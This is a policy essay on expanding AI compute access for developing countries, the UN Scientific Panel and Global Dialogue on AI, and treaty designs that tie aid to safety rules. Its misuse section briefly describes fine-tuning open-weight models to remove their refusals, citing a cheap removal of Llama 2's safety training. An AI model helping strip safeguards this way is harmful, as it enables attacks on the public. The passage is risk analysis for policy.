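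Cassava's site filled up sooner than the company expected, unlike India's pool. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, quotes Ziaad Suleman, who runs the company's South African business, as saying "There’s no point in just having the GPUs for the sake of it". Cassava is spending its own and its investors' money, so it has good reason to add chips only when someone will pay for them. The comparison with India isn't quite fair, because 2,000 GPUs are much easier to fill than 38,000. It also doesn't show who the customers are. A clinic in Lilongwe probably can't pay the full price that a bank in Johannesburg can, so a donor who wanted the clinic to benefit would have to buy time for it.

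Cassava now hopes to have 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030, which Suleman calls an aspiration, and is reportedly seeking up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors to buy more. The Cape Town site does well on the first two of the Oxford researchers' three questions, since it is in Africa and an African group owns it. But nearly all of its value is in chips from one American company, which needs the US government's permission to sell them to some countries.

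### Local data centres and development finance

A country that wants control over its own machines can borrow to build a data centre. It then decides who uses the machines, although the lender may set conditions and the chip supplier can still refuse to sell replacements. Building a data centre also requires far more from the country than using computing credits does.

The first obstacle is unreliable electricity. The average sub-Saharan country has 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute (2024). A data centre can install batteries and generators, but these raise the price of every hour of computing. Skilled workers are also scarce. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025) says that most of the labour needed to install data centres in Africa comes from abroad.

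Large data centres can strain a country's power supply and public finances. In Kenya, G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, proposed a $1 billion data centre. The country produces about 3,000 megawatts of electricity and uses about 2,400 at its peak, and allAfrica quotes a warning that the project would have consumed more than half of the country's power. G42 reportedly also wanted the government to guarantee the full expansion, which would have left Kenyan taxpayers to cover the loss if customers had not come.

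A smaller centre would avoid most of this. In *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026), Cassava executive Boyd Chislett estimates that 40,000 GPUs need more than 100 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would need about 2.5 megawatts, or 0.1 per cent of Kenya's peak demand. On a still smaller scale, UNDP is setting up compute nodes for start-ups and universities. The nodes run on renewable energy when it is available, and UNDP has already paid for solar systems in six countries, including Malawi.

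The African Development Bank and UNDP launched a much larger plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February 2026. In October they said they would begin with five countries, which their announcement doesn't name, and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they will look for productive uses of AI, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together. UNDP (2026) describes the aim as "orchestrating USD 1 billion a year over the next decade".

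The initiative aims to orchestrate $10 billion, which means arranging for others to spend it. The announcement argues that the capital already exists and "needs a shared focus", and it invites governments, investors and charities to join. It doesn't specify a number of chips or any sum that either institution has set aside. The plan could still help, because a well-prepared project is easier to finance and many governments have no staff to prepare one. But a finance minister can't count on any of the $10 billion for next year's budget. The initiative also promises to contribute to 25 million jobs, but no one could hold a coordinating programme accountable for that.

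UNDP also signed a partnership with GSMA in October 2026, with better access to compute as its stated priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). Mobile operators would be useful partners because they already have buildings with power and fibre connections in nearly every African country, but the agreement has not yet given anyone a place to run a model. A smaller commercial project may be ready sooner. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports that three companies announced a South African AI cloud in August, with more than 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

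| Scheme | What exists | What is still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| India's national pool | 38,231 GPUs in March 2026; between 7,418 and 15,114 in use, depending on the count | 10,000 more, with five years of use bought in advance |
| Cassava | More than 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, all taken | A Johannesburg site with space for 20 megawatts; 40,000 GPUs in Africa by 2030 |
| AI 10 Billion | A joint programme and a decision to start with five countries | $1 billion a year from public and private sources; twenty countries by the end of 2027 |
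| UNDP and GSMA | A signed partnership | Better access to compute for African developers |

### What 1,000 GPUs cost for a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so running 1,000 GPUs all year takes 8.76 million GPU-hours. In mid-October 2026 customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips cost about three times as much in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column compares each total with the $33 million that every vulnerable country would get if the UN's proposed fund were split equally.

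| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPUs for a year | Share of $33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, price paid | $2.74 | $24.0 million | 73% |
| H100, advertised price | $3.53 | $30.9 million | 94% |
| B200 | $9.52 | $83.4 million | 253% |
| B300 | $10.85 | $95.0 million | 288% |

The $33 million would have to last about four years, which comes to roughly $8 million a year. If a country spent its whole yearly share on H100s at the lower price, it could rent about 340 of them but would have nothing left for salaries or data. If it spent a quarter, it could rent about 85.

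The newer chips do more work per hour, so the difference in what the same work costs is smaller than the difference in prices. But the H100 is usually good enough for running a modest model.

Buying in bulk lowers the price. In India's tenders, suppliers bid about ₹140 (roughly $1.50) an hour for an H100, before the user's subsidy. At that price, 1,000 of them would cost about $13 million a year. Indian officials say suppliers could not offer this price to customers abroad, so other countries shouldn't count on it. But several small countries that tendered together would surely get a better price than each would by renting alone.

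For most of the poorest countries, 1,000 GPUs would be far too many to start with. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide for applicants to the pool, suggests eight A100s, an older chip than the H100, for running a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model for a few users at a time. Malawi could run its pilot on one server of that size. With H100s, the server would cost $190,000 to $250,000 a year.

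### What such a cluster can do

A thousand H100s would fill 125 servers of eight chips each. The largest open-weight models may need two or more servers per copy, so the cluster could run dozens of copies, each answering many people at once. That might be enough to give every ministry, university and public hospital in a small country a capable assistant. Cassava already offers something similar. It runs Nvidia's open Nemotron models on its own machines and sells access to them, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

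The country's engineers could also adapt open-weight models with local data, which often takes a few servers for a few days. They could train a medium-sized model from scratch, although this would occupy most of the cluster for a long time. Sarvam's grant came to about twice as many GPU-hours as the cluster would provide in a year.

The cluster could not train a frontier model. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had around 200,000 GPUs at a single site in Memphis, so 1,000 GPUs of the same kind would take two centuries to do what that site did in a year. Frontier companies have grown since then, and trying to catch up with them using a cluster of this size would waste money.

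Even well-supported companies have turned to running other people's models. In November 2026 Sarvam said it would offer a service that runs open-weight models, including several from China. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call it legitimate to ask whether a company with subsidised GPUs should build a business on foreign models, but they blame government policy more than the company. The shift may simply reflect customer demand. Kate estimates that more than 60% of the Indian start-ups asking for GPUs want to run models, although training still uses about 80% of the GPU hours.

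### Does wider access to compute increase the risk of misuse?

Some people who support frontier-risk rules worry about spreading compute more widely. Someone who wants to attack a power grid or make a pathogen might use a cluster to train a dangerous model, retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing requests, or run many copies of a model to search for weaknesses in other people's software. A new cluster with cheap computing time and little supervision would give them another place to try.

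The usual reply is that the amounts are too small to matter. A thousand GPUs are half of one per cent of what xAI had in Memphis. The US government has accepted a version of this argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration, worried about misuse, issued a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most countries but exempted orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs, more than the cluster in this example. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

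The reply is convincing for training a new model but not for retraining an existing one, which takes very little compute. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200. A better reply here is that an attacker doesn't need a donor's cluster, because anyone with a credit card can rent a GPU for a few dollars an hour. The danger comes almost entirely from the published weights, so refusing Malawi a server would prevent very little.

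Running many copies is the harder case, because more chips allow more attempts. An intruder who took over a 1,000-GPU cluster for a day would get about $66,000 worth of computing time, and there might be no cloud company watching for suspicious use, as there normally is. Small public clusters may well have weaker security than large commercial ones. This is a good reason to pay for a security team along with the chips, and to limit how many GPUs each account can use.

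The argument based on the small amounts of computing power involved also gets weaker as projects grow. A company with 40,000 recent GPUs in one place could probably train a model that would have led the field in 2023, and G42's plan for Kenya was larger than that. Governments that want to monitor large training runs would need the cooperation of every country that hosted such a site, which gives them a reason to include those countries in writing the rules. Some proposals would make access to regional GPU pools depend on safety commitments.

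Donors who fear misuse will tend to prefer cloud credits, because the provider can close an account within minutes and nobody can resell the chips. Recipients distrust credits largely because the provider can cut off their access so easily. A contract could narrow the disagreement by letting the provider suspend an individual user for a stated cause, with a right of appeal, while forbidding it to cut off the whole country without notice.

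National pools can check users themselves, as India's does when it approves applicants. But slow approval is one reason India's chips sit idle. A new pool could let anyone with a verified identity start a small job at once, and keep human review for requests to use hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Most of the work a poorer country needs, including the crop adviser, would not have to wait for review.

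## Giving countries a say in the evidence and the rules

A server would let Malawi run its crop adviser, but not help decide which models are too dangerous to release. The UN offers two new bodies for that purpose. The Panel's 40 scientists and other experts assess the evidence on AI, and every government can discuss what to do about it at the yearly Dialogue. Neither body can make rules, so they help a poorer country only if they change the views of the governments that do, and the rules those governments write.

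### How the two bodies work

The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members reach the Panel in four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call, and candidates declare any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.
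2. He chooses 40 people for their expertise, while balancing disciplines, regions, gender and levels of technological development. He has to consider governments' nominations but need not accept them.
3. He leaves out UN employees and takes no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation.
4. The General Assembly appoints the 40 for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity.

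More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about severe AI risks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Each year the Panel writes a report that has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs on subjects it picks. It could tell governments that a model's safeguards fail more often in Zulu than in English, for example, but it couldn't tell them to keep the model off the market until the developer fixes the safeguards. No government or UN office has to approve the findings. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue and discusses its work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

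The Dialogue lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary. The 2027 co-chairs will also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the General Assembly can decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. For now, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution).

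The resolution also keeps military AI off both agendas, although the UN advisory body had counted it among the neglected subjects. Guterres still called for controls on "killer robots" in his opening speech in Geneva, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

### The vote and the American objection

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly considered Guterres's list of 40 names, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against (the United States and Paraguay), and two abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, an AP report in The Pioneer.

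The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

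The American objection is wrong if taken literally, because neither body can regulate anything, but it makes more sense as a worry about indirect effects. If more than a hundred governments accept the Panel's account of which AI systems are dangerous, they may eventually write it into laws that American companies have to follow. This potential influence on laws is also roughly why poorer countries want the Panel.

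The United States still has some involvement in the two bodies. Two Americans sit on the Panel, and a White House adviser spoke in Geneva about AI adoption and economic growth. But the US government has more control over frontier developers than any other government does, and it has told the UN in advance that it doesn't accept the UN's role.

### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. By nationality, its members divide among the UN's regional groups as follows.

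| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Eastern European | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| African | 8 | 20% | 28% |

This is much better balanced than the initiatives that left out 118 countries. The Western group still has about one member for every two of its states, compared with one for every seven in Africa. Africa's share looks fairer by population, since about a fifth of the world's people live there. Four members come from the least developed countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda).

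The members' nationalities overstate their geographic spread, however, because several work far from home. Most of the 40 are academics. Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Rita Orji of Nigeria works at Dalhousie University in Canada, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zurich. They may know their home countries' problems well, but they don't have to work with those countries' power cuts or research budgets. The resolution limits how many members can share a nationality or an affiliation, but not how many can work in the same country.

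Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for the G77, is more concerned about employers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, although governments widely agreed that the Panel should be independent of such companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, for example, does research for Microsoft in Nairobi, so his seat counts towards both Africa's total and the industry's. Some members from industry could be useful, because companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and know things about them that outsiders don't. But members who assess their employer's products have a conflict of interest even if they declare it.

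### How much governments should steer the scientists

Oweke mainly argues that a scientific panel needs political support as well as independence. Nobody trusts the science if governments interfere too much, but governments may ignore science they had no part in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by letting governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists judge the evidence. Each round takes six or seven years.

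Developing countries wanted a much weaker version for AI. By Oweke's account, they asked for a limited way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the Panel. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not say how the Panel should set its own rules. After the vote, the British delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

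The developing countries asked for more say over the Panel and did not get it, but they may be better off without the full model used by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries by consensus. A similar procedure for the Panel could have let the United States hold up every report of a body it had voted against. It would also have favoured countries that can send a large team to argue over each line. A modest compromise would be to let governments propose questions in public but give them no power over the answers.

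The Panel's funding could also revive the complaint about who sets the agenda. Its secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, for contributions that made its work possible. Nothing suggests that these donors influenced the text, but a few small contributions from developing countries would make the Panel harder to dismiss as a rich-country project.

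### What the Panel wrote about

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work and more than 60 online meetings. A rough count of the 31 pages of findings, assigning each part to its main subject, does not support the complaint about agenda, which implies that such a report would dwell on severe risks and neglect poorer countries.

| Main subject | Pages |
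|---|---|
| Human rights, disinformation, culture and children | 8 |
| Severe risks, such as loss of control and cyberattacks, and the difficulty of testing for them | 5 |
| Health, education, farming and the economy | 5 |
| Inequality between countries in computing, languages and capacity | 5 |
| Technical progress | 5 |
| Governance methods and open-source AI | 3 |

Inequality and development together take up about twice as much space as severe risks.

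The report's headline was about safety, and page counts don't capture that emphasis. According to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. In the executive summary, the Panel (2026) warned that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

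The Panel also treated some problems of poorer countries as safety problems. It noted that safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. It reported that machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In a hospital, that mistake could kill someone. The Panel sees the AI divide as partly a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops, which is close to what the objectors have been saying.

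The available research is a less visible source of bias. The Panel assesses existing studies, and it acknowledged that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. On jobs, for instance, it cited falling employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI and almost no effect in Denmark, but we can infer little about Dhaka from either result. Even a fair summary of the literature will therefore reflect its funders' priorities. A donor could help fix this by funding studies in poorer countries, but changing the Panel's membership can't.

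Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, had set a more demanding test three months earlier. Danish, a programme officer at the South Centre, wanted the Panel to examine three subjects:

- **Who gains from AI**, including the value of the data that companies take from developing countries. The Panel called the distribution of gains "the unresolved core question" but gave no figure for the data.
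- **Which ways of sharing benefits work.** The Panel wrote that the proposed Global Fund for AI "may help", without assessing it or any alternative.
- **Whether the many AI forums reflect developing countries' priorities.** The Panel listed the forums and called them partial and ad hoc, but did not compare their agendas with those countries' priorities.

This is a partial pass at best, although three months was very little time.

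Other critics think the Panel is too lenient with companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", but the Panel's doesn't mention people. Salvaggio argues that this directs attention to what AI might do and away from the people who build it, and traces it partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The criticism of the definition is fair. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel also wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, so lawmakers who read past the definition could easily tell whom to regulate.

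### The first Dialogue

More than 60 ministers came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives more than 170. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador had described many governments as "eager to finally have a say".

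Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, had already adopted several resolutions on AI. He probably meant the seven main initiatives outside the UN, since the advisory body found that a similar number of countries, 118, were in none of them. If so, the figure is still impressive, and it shows that the Dialogue included the countries those initiatives had left out.

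The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first.

The co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

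1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing, data and skills still determine who benefits, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring existing efforts together.

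None of the four points mentions loss of control or dangerous capabilities, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's main themes. But the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that some leaders, including Ireland's president, warned that top companies were moving towards AI that improves itself with less human control, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop it from crossing dangerous thresholds. Ireland is rich but builds no frontier models, so it has its own reason to want a forum where countries without such models can speak.

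At a meeting later that month organized by Brookings and a European think tank, more than one expert saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear. The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN can't counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but could strengthen other countries' collective position.

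### Did being there change anything?

The best evidence of influence would be a text or priority that changed because the newcomers were present. The co-chairs' summary may be one example, since two of its four points concern capacity, which governments had ranked first and most other groups had not. But in the 2024 Compact, governments had already promised to help developing countries use and govern AI, so the summary may only repeat that promise with more emphasis.

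The Panel's choice of subjects is a more likely example of governments' influence. In its July report, the Panel listed likely topics for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and governance methods, but not capacity-building. It also promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and to accept new tasks from member states. In November it published a brief on capacity-building. China had asked the Panel in February to treat this as a core issue, and the G77 had pressed for it in Geneva. The July list was open-ended, so the Panel may already have planned the brief, but the sequence is what one would expect if it had listened to the governments.

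Child safety is a weaker case. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test AI systems specifically for children before giving children access, with independent oversight. The Panel had reported that about 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. This harm in poorer countries seems to have reached the agenda, but G7 leaders had adopted their own declaration on children's safety online three weeks earlier.

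There is little sign so far that the newcomers changed anyone's rules on severe risks, and proposals for the next step could even reduce their influence. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the safety theme in Geneva with Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaign groups together. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), calls for independent testing before release and a common UN baseline for safety. They would build the baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, a G7 code of conduct, company commitments from the Seoul summit and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

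This would be quick and would spare small countries from drafting rules from scratch. But of those four texts, only UNESCO's comes from a body in which nearly every country has a vote. Unless governments can reopen the other three, a baseline made this way would turn the clubs' priorities into the UN's. A designer could start from the existing texts, give countries that did not write them a fixed period to propose changes, and publish a reply to each proposal. Outsiders could then count how many changes were adopted.

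Bogantes Zamora and Finlay say the Panel's scientists and the diplomats work separately. They also want a formal channel between the two groups and a trust fund to pay for participation. Without more reliable funding than today's voluntary donations, some of the 111 newcomers could easily miss the next meeting.

### Who still writes the binding rules

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the second Dialogue for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. They will lead the consultations on the common understandings, so a very small state will help draft the first text that governments negotiate in this process.

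Guterres wants it to lead to something stronger. In Bridgetown he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He leaves office before either body meets that request. The experts at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

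For now, the binding rules on frontier developers come from national and regional law. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell there, and California's SB 53 includes requirements to report serious AI incidents. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but compliance is voluntary. Malawi has no vote on EU or California law. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months in the summer of 2026 without needing the consent of any country outside the EU, although companies elsewhere had been preparing to comply.

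Countries can benefit from AI without having a say in these laws. In Kiribati, AI monitoring has helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, who heads UNDP's work in Asia and the Pacific, called such gains "wins within a system the Pacific did not design", according to Global Issues.

The most realistic way for the new bodies to influence binding rules is probably for lawmakers to borrow from them. Suppose the common understandings of 2027 asked frontier developers to test their safeguards in widely spoken languages that now get little testing, such as Hausa or Bengali. The request wouldn't be binding, but the European Commission could put the same test into its guidance for developers, which would give companies that wanted to sell in Europe a strong reason to run it. Nigeria and Bangladesh would then have helped to change a rule they had no vote on, and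 anyone could check this by comparing the two texts.

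## Linking help to safety rules

If the European Commission required tests in Hausa, developers would pay for them rather than Nigeria. But other frontier-risk rules would cost poorer countries money. An agreement might require every member to investigate serious AI incidents, check who rents large amounts of computing time, and test AI systems before hospitals use them. Malawi would have to hire people to do this, so its finance minister would want to know who pays, and whether Malawi must still comply if the money never arrives.

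### Three ways to link help and rules

Donors can offer help without tying it to safety rules. They might invite Malawi to join the agreement and fund its AI centre whether or not it joins. Most of the training courses and computing credits now on offer work roughly like this.

Donors can also offer Malawi the money on the condition that it accepts the rules. This is what people usually mean by conditionality, and what critics mean when they accuse donors of buying signatures.

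The agreement can instead make the duties conditional, so that Malawi has to follow the rules only if the money arrives. Developing countries won a version of this in the ozone treaty, but this approach gets much less attention in debates about AI.

A treaty can make help conditional on a country following safety rules, make the country's duty to follow them conditional on receiving help, or do both. If a donor breaks its promise when only the help is conditional, Malawi may already have passed the law and hired the inspectors, and it still has to obey the law. If Malawi's duties are also conditional, it can stop complying, and the donor loses the safety measures it wanted.

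### What an unreliable promise is worth

Suppose that following the rules would cost a country $10 million a year. Donors promise $20 million a year, but the finance ministry, judging by past promises, estimates a 40% chance that they will deliver. The promise is then worth $8 million a year on average, so the country should expect to lose $2 million a year by signing, even though the donors promised twice what the rules cost.

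The donors can improve it without promising another dollar, simply by agreeing that the duties apply only when the money comes.

| Deal | Money comes (40%) | Money does not come (60%) | Expected result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country must follow the rules either way | +$10 million | −$10 million | −$2 million |
| The rules apply only if the money comes | +$10 million | 0 | +$4 million |
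| The country gets the money without accepting the rules | +$20 million | 0 | +$8 million |

The clause is worth $6 million a year to the country, which is the cost of the rules multiplied by the chance that the money doesn't arrive. It is therefore worth more to countries that have less trust in donors.

Donors could also make the promise more reliable. At a 50% chance of delivery, the country breaks even without a clause. If donors put the money in a bank account they could not withdraw it from, and so raised the chance to 90%, the country could expect to gain $8 million a year after paying for the rules. That is as much as it would get from the untied offer in the last row, and the donors would get their safety measures nearly every year.

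The calculation leaves out how the rules benefit the country. If they prevented cyberattacks that would have cost it $3 million a year, even the first deal would be worth signing. The calculation also assumes that a government can stop following the rules as soon as the money stops, but it would have employment contracts to honour and perhaps a law to repeal. If the $20 million were a single payment, not a yearly one, the first deal would be far worse, since the country would have spent $30 million after three years.

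### The ozone treaty

The best precedent for conditional duties is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals, mainly in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. But China and India, which did not join at first, together had more than a third of the world's people, many of whom were about to buy their first refrigerator. If both countries had built up their industries with these chemicals, they could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

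Governments dealt with this partly by giving poorer countries more time. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could apply each limit ten years later than a rich country. Developing countries still had to pay for new factories, so in 1990 governments added a fund to cover "all agreed incremental costs".

The incremental cost is the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using the chemicals, and the new process saves it $300,000. The incremental cost is $1.7 million. The fund does not cover the share of a company that a foreign multinational owns, so if a multinational owned 40% of this one, the fund would pay about $1 million. The fund has also supported closures, agreeing in 1999 to give China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down their production of CFCs, the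 best known of the chemicals.

A 14-member committee has to agree to the spending, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for the rest. It tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members and a majority within each group. Donors and recipients therefore need each other's support to decide, for example, how much to pay for converting a factory in Lagos.

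The 1990 amendment also made the duties depend on the money. Under Article 5, whether developing countries carry out the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. The clause works in four steps:

1. A developing country takes every practicable step to comply.
2. If it still can't, because the money or technology fell short, it notifies the treaty's secretariat.
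3. The member governments consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do.
4. Until they have met, nobody can start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country.

This is weaker than a right to walk away, because the country must show that it tried and the other governments make the final decision. But it gives donors a good reason to pay on time.

The treaty also barred members from trading the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state has since ratified the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The fund has cost donors more than $4 billion since 1991, or well under $200 million a year.

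The clause's contribution to this success is impossible to isolate because the money, the extra time and the trade ban all worked toward the same result. Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, an advantage that AI governance lacks. Factories could keep making refrigerators without CFCs, but a hospital that loses access to a frontier model may have nothing as good to replace it.

### The nuclear treaty

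The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines firm duties with vague promises of help. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate on disarmament.

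The treaty promises "the fullest possible exchange" but sets no amount or deadline and creates no fund. A country that thinks it has received too little still has to accept the inspectors. It can avoid them only by leaving the treaty, which requires three months' notice and a declaration that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In the sum above, this case is the first row of the table.

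Many developing countries say that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises under the treaty. One grievance is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its members agree among themselves on what they will sell and to whom, and are especially strict about uranium enrichment technology. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. Countries that had accepted inspections for decades saw India get trade privileges without giving up its weapons. Another grievance is that the IAEA pays for inspections out of compulsory dues, while most of its technical projects depend on voluntary contributions. The oldest grievance is that the five nuclear powers still have their weapons.

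The exporters have a serious defence, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. That finding matters for any proposal to trade powerful AI models for good behaviour. The exchange has also done some good at little risk. For example, the IAEA helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised by radiation.

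Nearly every country has stayed in the treaty despite these complaints, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The most likely reason is that a government that gives up the bomb also wants its neighbours to give it up, so greater safety is part of what it gets in return. The same could be true of AI. Barbados, for example, would gain from a rule that prevented cyberattacks on its banks even if it never received a GPU.

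### The pandemic agreement

Poorer countries have more bargaining power when they hold something that rich countries need. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians might not have been able to get in a pandemic. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so they had to negotiate. In 2011 WHO members agreed that companies receiving flu samples would sign contracts promising vaccines or other benefits in return.

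The WHO pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend this to other dangerous pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic, participating companies would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. If they made a billion doses of a vaccine, at least 100 million would be free. The WHO would distribute the products according to need.

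The agreement puts sharing samples and sharing benefits "on an equal footing", but in practice the samples come first. A laboratory can post a genetic sequence online within hours, and nobody can take it back, while the vaccines may be a year away. The country that shared the sequence therefore needs a contract that already binds the company making the vaccines.

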